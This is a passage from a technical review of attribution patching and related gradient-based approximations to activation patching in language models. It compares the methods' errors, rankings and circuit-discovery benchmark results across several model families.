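The error with base-run gradients is therefore about −2 times the error with midpoint gradients. Combining the two estimates as $(B + 2C)/3$, which is Simpson's rule, cancels both errors. The relation is exact if $g$ is a polynomial of degree four or less. Since $B - C$ is about $g'''/8$, it also gives the size of the third-order error without any exact patching.

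The result holds only when the patch replaces everything that differs between the two runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove it for the last layer's output at the last position, and it extends to patches of a whole layer at all positions if the two prompts have the same length and are aligned. Most uses of AtP instead patch a single head or MLP unit. Exchanging the prompts then also changes the rest of the run, so the original and exchanged pairs no longer share one curve.

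The patch must also be short enough for the leading term to dominate. On the sigmoid, a patch from 6 to 5 fits the relation well, with errors of −0.00034 for $B$ and +0.00017 for $C$. For the patch from 6 to −2, $B$ is −0.430 and $C$ is −0.840. Both understate the effect, and the error of $B$ is about 12 times that of $C$. Simpson's rule gives −0.703, which is worse than the midpoint gradient alone.

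## Comparisons with exact patching, component by component

The formulas explain how AtP can fail, but finding out how often it does requires exact patching. Some researchers measure how far each estimate is from the exact effect, while others check whether the estimates rank the components correctly. The results can differ, since estimates that are all a quarter of the exact effect still give the correct ranking.

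In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) made an early comparison of the sizes of AtP's estimates and the exact effects. They patched edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component, in a four-layer transformer that completes Python docstrings. The estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The model has attention heads but no MLP layers, so no activation function could have caused the errors.

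Syed and colleagues also fitted a line to the scores and concluded from its slope of 0.531 that AtP makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope doesn't show this. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27} = 0.52$, so the two sets of scores have almost the same spread, and the slope is low because the points scatter. With the axes swapped, the slope would be about 0.51, and the same reasoning would suggest that AtP makes effects look about half as large as they are.

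AtP overestimates the effects of some individual edges. For one outlier, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its base value to its source value. The logit difference rose along a concave curve, steepest at the start, so extrapolating from the slope at the base value overestimated the total rise. Because the patch raised the logit difference, this edge has an inhibitory effect, which AtP exaggerated. The other outliers they examined start at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.

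### Finding the most important components

Kramár and colleagues compared rankings in four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as a separate component, and likewise each MLP unit after its activation function. Their prompts were:

- the pairs about Barcelona and about the drink in the bar;
- a pair of unrelated text fragments;
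- 120 pairs of name prompts built from six names;
- 100 pairs in which one prompt calls for "a" and the other for "an".

They measure the cost of verified recall, which for each number $K$ is the number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then verify components in ranked order until they have found the $K$ components with the largest exact effects. With a perfect ranking, verification would take $K$ passes. They compared AtP with verifying components in random order and with several methods that patch many components at once, in fixed blocks, nested blocks or random subsets.

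AtP needed far fewer passes than any of these alternatives, and AtP\* improved on it further. AtP\* missed only a small minority of the top components, as lowering the target from all of them to 90% showed. AtP was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated text fragments, so its success does not depend on carefully matched prompts.

On the Barcelona pair in Pythia-12B, many of the components that AtP ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches move a lot of attention, as expected from saturation. The QK fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. GradDrop helped less there, but it moved the most underranked MLP units much closer to their true ranks. Because GradDrop requires a fixed number of extra backward passes, it can have a worse summary score than the QK fix alone and still find components that the QK fix misses.

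These results concern only the ranking of components. Kramár and colleagues did not assess how close the estimates were to the exact effects, whether they had the right sign, or how many unimportant components had large estimates. They found similar rankings with three metrics.

The direction of patching mattered more. On the 120 name pairs, AtP\* did notably worse when the gradient was taken on the prompt where no name repeats, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. The softmax formula suggests it should do better there, because a head that divides its attention between two names has a large gradient. But AtP\* gains little from this because it already recomputes the softmax for queries and keys. Swapping the runs also changes the exact effects.

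### A bound on missed effects

Verifying the top of the list says nothing about the components below it. Kramár and colleagues therefore use random subsets to bound the largest effect that could remain there:

1. Choose a random subset by including each component with a small probability $p$. They tried 1% and 3%.
2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric.
3. Repeat this many times.
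4. For each component, take the average change over the subsets that contain it and subtract the average over the subsets that do not.

If effects simply add up, the difference in the last step is an unbiased estimate of the component's effect. Every run provides information about every component, so the number of runs need not grow in proportion to the number of components. Unlike a GradDrop score, the difference also has a sign, although Kramár and colleagues use only its size.

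The bound comes from testing, for each component outside the top of the list, the hypothesis that its effect is at least some threshold $\theta$. The test is Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose spreads may differ. If the test rejects the hypothesis for every component, no remaining effect is as large as $\theta$ at the chosen confidence level, and the smallest such $\theta$ is the bound. The overall p-value is the largest of the individual ones. Testing millions of components needs no further correction, because a single component with an effect of at least $\theta$ would make the claim that none remain false, and the test for that component already limits the risk of missing it.

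They tried this after setting aside the 1,024 components that AtP\* ranked highest. In one example, the bound revealed the largest missed component reasonably early. In another, with no large miss, the bound kept falling as the number of runs grew.

The weak point is the assumption that effects are additive. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions with the others. With $p = 0.01$ and interactions that sum to ten times the component's own effect, the error is 10% of that effect. If the interactions summed to a hundred times the effect, with the opposite sign, the estimate would be zero.

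### Errors by type of component

Zhang and Wang measured the size of these errors in five model families. In their general tests, they replaced one token of a factual prompt with a random token and used the log-probability of the right answer as the metric. The table gives the median relative error over all component-prompt pairs. Where an entry is a range, it covers several models.

| Where the patch is made | AtP | One HVP step |
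|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1–7.4% | 0.5–1.3% |
| MLP unit, before the activation function | 32.8–35.4% | 11.7–15.6% |
| MLP unit, after the activation function | 4.3–6.2% | 4.0–6.1% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Whole residual stream | 42.1–45.4% | 13.6–14.2% |

AtP approximates exact patching well for small components whose output goes straight into the residual stream. The approximation is poor just before a nonlinear function and for patches that replace a large part of the stream. Nanda reported the same pattern for head outputs and the residual stream in GPT-2 small.

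Attribution patching is much more accurate for small pieces of the residual stream than for the whole stream. Zhang and Wang also patched about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in this stream, at each of two layers of GPT-2 small. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was at least 0.9996.

The errors for attention heads depend on what replaces the original activations. When activations were set to zero or taken from another prompt, the median error ranged from 4.9% to 19.2% across four models. One run on Pythia-1B with random tokens had a median error of 42.6%, which Zhang and Wang attribute to unusually large patches.

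In GPT-2, the constant $L_3$, an estimated limit on how fast curvature can change along a patch, fell steadily with depth. Its median was 0.065 in the first layer and 0.0001 in the last, after which little of the model remains. Gemma-2-2B showed no such steady decline.

The median error is a poor guide to false negatives. It can be 5% even when attribution patching completely misses one component in ten, and a researcher looking for a circuit cares most about a few components with large effects.

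### Errors for the largest effects

Zhang and Wang report a separate figure for those components. They average the absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, then divide by the range of exact effects. The table shows nine of their fourteen combinations of model and task. In the greater-than task, a prompt says that a war lasted from, for example, 1742 to "17", and the model should complete the second year so that it is later than the first.

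| Task and model | AtP | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | IG, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
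| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – |

One HVP step reduced the error in thirteen of the fourteen cases. The exception was Pythia-410M on the name task, where it raised the error from 22% to 47%. The patches there are so long that a single step overshoots. Five shorter steps reduced the error to 18%.

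With equal compute, five HVP steps and ten-point IG were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks. HVP did better on the other two, by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

Zhang and Wang applied IG to one head at a time, which should converge on the exact effect as the number of points grows. But on the name task in Pythia-410M, the remaining error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Since more points did not reduce the error, curvature along the patch is unlikely to explain it. A more likely cause is a mismatch between the patches used for the estimates and those used for the exact effects, or limited numerical precision.

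If the same problem affects the factual prompts, the errors measured on them are weak evidence about AtP. AtP's errors on these prompts are 42% to 69%, and ten-point IG lowers them by only 5 to 11 percentage points, to between 32% and 64%. In that case, only this reduction would be clearly due to the linear approximation.

The overall rankings show the same pattern. Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and exact effects, averaged over prompts, ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on names to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts, so AtP ordered 68% to 86% of head pairs correctly. One HVP step changed the correlation by at most 0.015, although it removed most of the median error. Much of the misordering must therefore have a cause other than curvature, perhaps the many heads with nearly equal, tiny effects.

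### Local or downstream causes

Zhang and Wang trace most of AtP's error to the downstream network, but their measurements support this for some components and contradict it for others.

For head outputs, the claim is true by construction, because the head's own softmax comes before the point of measurement.

For MLP units before the activation function, the evidence favours a local cause of the error, the activation function itself. Measuring the same units after the activation function, which removes only that function from the approximation, lowered the median error from 35.2% to 4.3% in Pythia-410M and from 35.4% to 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. One HVP step, which uses the curvature of the whole network, takes more compute and lowered the error only to 11.7% and 15.6%, respectively.

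A test of different metrics on 128 units in the last layer of Pythia-410M (layer 23, counting from zero) gives further evidence. With the raw logit as the metric, AtP's error before the activation function was still 33.3%, almost as large as across the whole model. Little of this error can come from the downstream network, because only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow these units' activation functions.

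As evidence against a local cause for attribution patching's errors, Zhang and Wang report that a correction based on the activation function's own curvature, $\tfrac12 f''(z)\,\delta^2$, produced errors above 750%. But this correction, like their comparison of curvatures, omits the factor $\partial M/\partial h$, so its failure doesn't show that local corrections fail.

Their comparison with AtP\* is inconclusive for attention because they had no official code and tested their own version. With that version, the median error for heads in Pythia-410M fell from 4.4% to 2.9%, compared with 1.0% for one HVP step. They describe the softmax part as linearising the backward pass through the softmax, whereas the original QK fix recomputes the softmax exactly. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original sets one layer's gradient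 to zero at a time. They also list AtP\* as needing one backward pass, but the original GradDrop needs one for every layer.

They tested this version on head outputs and MLP units, whose estimates the original QK fix does not change. The rankings from Kramár and colleagues are still the direct evidence on whether it works.

Both causes therefore contribute to the error, and which one dominates depends on where the patch is made. Just before a softmax or an activation function, a local correction removes a large error with little extra computation. No such correction exists for head outputs or the residual stream, so a method has to account for the later layers.

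### How well the reliability score works

A high reliability score is meant to flag an unreliable estimate. On 3,600 estimates for heads and MLP units in Pythia-410M, the score's rank correlation with the actual relative error was 0.48. Zhang and Wang also tested whether the score detects relative errors above 50%, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.70. This is the probability that a randomly chosen estimate with such an error has a higher score than a randomly chosen estimate without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

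At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 89% of the bad estimates. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had bad estimates, so it works better for ruling out bad estimates than for finding them.

The same figures imply that about 16% of the estimates were bad and that the score marked about 31% of the good ones. If scores were randomly ordered within the marked and unmarked groups, the area under the curve would be 0.79. The reported 0.70 is lower, so bad estimates must have been less common at higher scores within the marked group. On this sample, the score works better as a yes-or-no test than as a ranking.

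Performance was much better when the smallest patches, or the components with the smallest exact effects, were excluded. In each of the other three quarters, the area was above 0.97 in every model tested. Researchers can apply only the patch-size restriction in practice, because they know the size of a patch but not the size of its exact effect before they run any exact measurement.

Correcting only the marked components can save a lot of compute. For GPT-2 on the name task, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the benefit of HVP with 28% of the compute. On three other models, a score threshold of 0.3 marked 7% to 19% of components. Correcting them lowered the median error by 10% to 30%, far less than a full correction does.

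### Relevance patching

RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, has the same cost as AtP but changes the backward pass. It replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The rules are simple:

- **Activation functions:** GELU and SiLU multiply their input $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1, which is $\Phi(z)$ or $\sigma(z)$. RelP holds this factor at its base-run value, so $f(z)/z$ takes the place of the slope.
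- **Products:** In gated units, RelP halves the gradient at the multiplication.
- **Normalisation:** RelP treats the scale by which the model divides the residual stream as a constant.
- **Linear layers and attention:** The gradient stays as in AtP. A rule that holds attention weights constant exists, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use it in these tests.

The activation rule removes the negative slope that gives AtP's estimates the wrong sign. Here is how it does on the units from the earlier examples, with the unit's value as the metric:

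| Patch | Exact | AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, −2 to 2 | +2.00 | −0.36 | +0.48 |
| GELU, −2 to 2 | +2.00 | −0.34 | +0.09 |
| SiLU, −3 to 3 | +3.00 | −0.53 | +0.28 |
| SiLU, −1 to −7 | +0.26 | −0.43 | −1.61 |
| Gated SiLU unit, $g$ from −4 to 3, $u$ from 0.5 to 4 | +11.47 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

For SiLU at −2, the factor is $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$, and multiplying it by the change of 4 gives an estimate of 0.48. This has the right sign but is still about four times too small. The estimate is 22 times too small for GELU, and it would remain zero for a ReLU unit that is off.

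The rule doesn't always fix the sign. When a patch switches off a unit that is already slightly negative, as in the fourth row, RelP's estimate has the wrong sign and a larger error than AtP's. For the gated unit, the estimate is still negative because the change in $u$ passes through a gate whose base-run value is just below zero. RelP therefore corrects some errors at units that are off, but its coefficients come from the base run and don't account for a gate that opens later.

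Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of name prompts in eight models. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, with a logit difference as the metric. The table gives each method's Pearson correlation with exact patching, AtP first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
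| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

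RelP improves greatly on AtP for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For attention outputs, AtP agreed well with exact patching in most models, and RelP did slightly worse than AtP in GPT-2 small. Both methods did poorly in Qwen2-7B, one of the two largest gated models for which either study reports sizes or correlations on the name task.

A high correlation does not show that the estimated effects are the right size. If RelP estimated every effect at a quarter of its true size, its correlation with exact patching would still be perfect. A few large effects can also dominate a Pearson correlation, so the near-zero correlation for GPT-2 large could come from a small number of very bad estimates.

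The tests apply all the rules at once, so they don't show which one matters most. For the residual stream, the normalisation rule is a good candidate. Kramár and colleagues analysed the same idea in a toy model that only rescales a vector to length one. Treating the scale as a constant helps when the patch turns the vector by more than 60 degrees, and often hurts when the new vector is close to the old one. If a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), a constant scale gives exactly the right answer, while the ordinary gradient misses the fall in the first entry. If the patch only stretches (1, 0) to (1.2, 0), the rescaled vector does not change. The ordinary gradient correctly gives zero, but a constant scale gives a change of 0.2. Patches of the whole stream often turn the vector a long way, while patches of a single head often leave it close to the original, which fits the pattern in the table.

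AtP's accuracy on the same kind of component can differ between models, so good results in one model are weak evidence about another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched the residual stream in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In the modules that generate the movements, AtP closely tracked exact patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in $\pi_{0.5}$.

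### Errors that recur

AtP's errors follow patterns. Zhang and colleagues found that in GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, errors on the same prompt tended to share a sign, and a component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on another. Their method, Guided-AP, uses these patterns to correct unchecked estimates.

One way to correct the estimates for a single prompt is to measure a small sample of components exactly, drawn evenly from large and small estimates, and add the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. The remaining exact measurements are then used to verify the largest estimates. On MLP units in Gemma-2-9B, a gated model, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the measurements for verification. Because the sample leaves fewer measurements for verifying large estimates, the method helps only when the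 remaining errors mostly share a sign and are close in value.

A component's average estimate over many prompts can be corrected by adding its average error on earlier prompts. For attention heads on factual prompts, this correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%. Using the earlier exact measurements as the average effects gave errors 6 to 15 times as large as those of the corrected estimates, because a component's error varies less between prompts than its effect does.

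Averaging AtP estimates over prompts dilutes errors that depend on a particular prompt pair, such as those from most near-cancellations, but leaves a component's persistent error in place. The learned correction does little when a component's errors are large but change sign from prompt to prompt, because their average is close to zero. In that case, accurate effects for individual prompts still require exact patching.

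## Tests on whole circuits

Researchers usually estimate the effects of single components to find a circuit, so an error matters only if it changes which components they keep. To test a circuit, they replace the activations outside it with those from another prompt and check whether the model behaves as before. This changes thousands of activations at once, while activation patching measures the effect of changing one. A method can therefore find a good circuit even if it estimates single effects poorly, and accurate estimates don't guarantee a good circuit.

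### From edge scores to a circuit

Most of these tests divide the model into nodes, which are attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges between them. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies AtP to each of them. With $z_u$ for the output of node $u$ and $x_v$ for the input of a later node $v$, the score is

$$e_{uv} = \left(z_u^{\text{source}} - z_u^{\text{base}}\right) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{base}}$$

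The loss $L$ is usually the metric with its sign reversed, so helpful edges have positive scores and inhibitory edges have negative ones. These signs are the opposite of those of $\Delta$.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, turn the scores into a circuit with a greedy search. They start from the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that feeds the circuit built so far. They then discard any node that has no input or no output within the circuit. This gave more faithful circuits than keeping the top-scoring edges.

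To test the result, they run the base prompt again but compute the input of every node as

$$x_v = \sum_{u} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z_u^{\text{source}} \right]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. The output $z_u$ comes from the current run, so it may itself differ from the base run if some of the edges into $u$ are outside the circuit. Faithfulness compares the metric of this run, $M(C)$, with that of the full model and that of an empty circuit, in which every edge carries source activations:

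$$f(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{full}) - M(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model's metric. The value can exceed 1 because a circuit without the inhibitory edges may favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

### Signed or absolute scores

A researcher who keeps the edges with the highest signed scores leaves out the inhibitory ones. One who goes by absolute size includes them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, argue that both choices are legitimate because they serve different goals, and their benchmark has a measure for each. It tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them. With $C_k$ for the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the edges, the measures are

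$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds edges that help performance, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. Researchers compute CPR on circuits chosen by signed score and CMD on circuits chosen by absolute score.

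Errors about inhibition affect the two measures differently. In an invented example, a model has four edges with additive effects of +6, −3, +2 and −1. The table shows what happens when a method scores the other three edges correctly but gets the −3 edge right, misses it, or reverses its sign.

| Estimate for the edge of −3 | Average faithfulness, signed choice | Average distance from 1, absolute choice |
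|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.56 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| +3 | 1.13 | 0.25 |

Missing the inhibitory edge more than doubles the CMD but hardly lowers the signed score. Reversing the edge's sign hardly changes the CMD but lowers the signed score a lot. A good CMD is therefore no evidence that a method gets signs right.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues, whose own method is discussed below, object that CMD penalises methods for detecting inhibitory components. This can happen when edges are chosen by the absolute size of their effects. With effects of −5, +3, +3 and +3, the inhibitory edge is chosen first, and perfect estimates give an average distance of 1.13, which is worse than the 0.50 for a method that misses that edge. In the table's example, though, CMD penalises the method that misses the inhibitory edge.

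Both integrals give most of their weight to large circuits. With the trapezoidal rule that Mueller and colleagues use, the circuits with 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges account for 85% of the total, and all circuits with 2% or less account for about 3%. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain every edge gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which is close to what random rankings score on the benchmark. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance, but MIB scores contain little information about circuits that small.

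### Moving every component at once

Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG to deal with flat regions. It blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

$$e_{uv}^{\text{IG}} = \left(z_u^{\text{source}} - z_u^{\text{base}}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{blend } k/m}$$

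The method uses five blends, so it takes about five times as much compute as EAP, however many edges the model has. It also works with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which EAP can't use. This metric measures how far the model's output has moved from its original output, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero in the base run but nonzero in a blended run.

Integrated gradients for one component gives that component's exact effect, but EAP-IG does not, because every activation in the model changes from one blend to the next. For example, suppose two components have activations $x$ and $y$, either is enough for the right answer, and the metric is $x + y - xy$. Both activations are 1 in the base run and 0 in the source run. Patching $x$ alone leaves the metric at 1, so its exact effect is zero, and the slope in the base run, $1 - y$, is also zero. EAP-IG moves both activations together,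 so the average slope is 0.5 and each component gets a score of −0.5 under the report's usual sign convention. The two scores add up to −1, the effect of patching both.

EAP-IG thus detects backup components that exact patching misses. This is useful for finding a circuit, because the test replaces everything outside the circuit at once, but it is a drawback for learning what a single component does.

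Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG in GPT-2 small on six tasks: the name task, greater-than, gendered pronouns after job titles, capitals and their countries, subject-verb agreement, and naming an object's category. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task and more faithful on many. Circuits from exact patching were sometimes better than both. Both EAP and EAP-IG circuits contained most of the nodes in circuits that researchers had found by causal interventions, even where their faithfulness differed, so overlap with a known circuit is weak evidence that a new circuit is faithful.

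A straight path between two prompts can still run mostly through flat regions. Suppose that blending the prompts moves a key's score advantage evenly from 20 to −20, which takes its attention weight from 1 to 0. The five points fall at 20 (the base value), 12, 4, −4 and −12, and all miss the steep part of the sigmoid around zero. The estimate is therefore only 28% of the true change.

EAP-GP, which Lin Zhang, Dong and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses this by choosing a path that avoids saturated regions. Zhang and Wang cite it among the methods that improve the faithfulness of circuits, but do not include it in their comparisons. The gradients add up to the same total change along any path between the same two end points, but the choice of path affects both numerical accuracy and how that change is divided among the components. In the example with two interchangeable components, a path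 that moves $x$ first and then $y$ gives $x$ a score of 0 and $y$ a score of −1.

### When the attended tokens carry the same information

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a similar problem inside a single attention head. Their starting point is the gradient of an attention score. As before, $s_j$ is the score of key $j$, $a_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. The derivatives of the softmax give

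$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k \neq j} a_j a_k\, g_k$$

Since the weights add up to one, $1 - a_j$ is the sum of all the other weights. Putting this into the first term gives

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Each term contains the other key's weight and the difference between two gradients. The sum is small if one key has nearly all the weight, which is ordinary saturation. It is also small if the tokens with substantial weights all affect the metric in the same way, because the differences are then zero.

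Edin and colleagues give the example of an attention head with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values (1, 1, 0). If the metric is the head's output, which is 1, its gradients with respect to the first two weights are both 1, but its gradient with respect to every score is 0. Removing either of the first two tokens from the softmax moves all the weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third token and lowers the output to 0.

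They call this attention self-repair. It differs from saturation because the softmax is not flat here. A small change in the scores moves a lot of weight between the first two tokens, but this has no effect on the output. It also isn't an error of AtP, since exact patching of either score gives zero too, as does the QK fix. A method that gives these scores a large value is instead measuring the effect of changing several of them together.

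To see how common this is, Edin and colleagues looked for attention patterns in which at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients, among the patterns most important for the output. Every input had some, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, lowering the two largest scores together usually had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of lowering each one separately. The count depends on thresholds that they chose only to get a countable set of cases, so it doesn't show what share of a model's important attention patterns has the problem.

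### How GIM changes the backward pass

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), scores edges as EAP does, and takes about as much compute, but changes the backward pass in three ways:

- **Temperature:** GIM divides the attention scores by 2 and recomputes the softmax before taking its derivatives. This spreads the weights more evenly.
- **Normalisation:** It treats the scale by which the model divides the residual stream as a constant, as RelP does.
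- **Products:** It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. These are queries and keys, attention weights and values, and the two factors of a gated MLP unit.

The forward pass stays the same. The higher temperature helps because it gives more weight to tokens that differ from the dominant ones. It can't help in the example above because the third weight is exactly zero, but a real softmax never produces an exact zero. The calculation below uses weights of (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) and the same values, and applies only the temperature step to patches that lower a score by 8.

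| Patch | Exact effect | AtP | Temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score only | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| First two scores together | −0.96 | −0.08 | −0.50 |

At the higher temperature, the estimate for the joint patch is much better, though still about half the true size. The estimate for a single score gets worse, going from 4 times too large to 25 times too large. GIM is therefore not always a better approximation of exact patching.

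Halving the gradient at products corrects the same double counting as in RelP, but it assumes that a component contributes equally to both factors. Edin and colleagues admit that this assumption can fail for a single head, which may write something that affects only the queries.

### Results on the benchmark

The table compares the methods on MIB, using Edin and colleagues' results for GIM. EAP-IG here is the version that blends the input embeddings. The multiple-choice questions are about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and the science questions come from school tests.

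| Task and model | CPR: EAP | EAP-IG | GIM | CMD: EAP | EAP-IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Names, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 1.29 | 3.20 | 3.54 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | 2.54 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
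| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 1.49 | 1.64 | 2.52 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.65 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Easy science, Gemma-2-2B | 1.08 | 1.53 | 2.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Easy science, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Hard science, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.65 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

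GIM has the highest CPR of the three in every row. Its average is 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. On CMD the averages are almost equal, at 0.07, 0.07 and 0.08. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B, plain EAP does best on CMD and GIM does worst.

With a CPR of 3.54, the smaller circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does, so they aren't faithful copies of it. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 and counts for a quarter of the score, so the smaller circuits must average about 4.4. Their faithfulness is this high because they keep the helpful edges and leave out the inhibitory ones.

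Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM does well on CPR because it separates positive from negative contributions better. The invented four-edge example supports this explanation, since reversed signs lower CPR but leave CMD unchanged. However, ranking the helpful edges better could also raise CPR, and on several tasks CMD was already so close to zero that it had little room to improve. Comparing GIM's signs with those from exact patching would settle the question.

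It is also unclear which of the three changes produces the gains. Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time only in a different test, which scores input tokens and measures how much the output changes when the top-ranked tokens are removed. For Gemma-2-2B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.59. The score fell to 0.09 without the halved gradients, to 0.37 without the frozen normalisation, and only to 0.53 without the raised temperature. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, dropping the temperature change improved the score on five of six datasets. The temperature change therefore seems to matter least in these tests, although it corrects for attention self-repair, the paper's main theoretical finding.

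### The conflict with component-level errors

Zhang and Wang viewed GIM less favourably. For the five heads with the largest exact effects, its errors were significantly larger than those of plain AtP on 12 of 13 tasks. On the name task in GPT-2, the error rose from 18% with AtP to 55% with GIM. The exception was the greater-than task in GPT-2, where the error fell from 44% to 41%. GIM also identified fewer of the most important heads. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, AtP's top five contained 46% of the true top five, and GIM's contained 24%.

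In the same paper, GIM had a lower median error than AtP over all heads in Pythia-410M (2.6% versus 4.4%) and for MLP units before the activation function (31.4% versus 35.2%). These results are compatible, because the median mostly reflects the many heads with small effects.

The formulas suggest how this might happen. If a head affects the output only through the queries of a later head, GIM halves its estimate twice, once where queries meet keys and once where attention weights meet values. A correct estimate therefore shrinks to a quarter of its size, unless the higher temperature makes up for it. The higher temperature can also cause overestimates. Suppose that a head attends to two tokens and a patch lowers one token's score advantage over the other from 6 to 5. The token's attention weight falls by 0.004. AtP estimates a fall of 0.002, while the softmax derivative at a temperature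 of 2 gives 0.045, more than ten times the exact value. For a patch from 6 to −2, the higher temperature greatly improves the estimate, raising it from 0.02 to 0.36 when the exact fall is 0.88.

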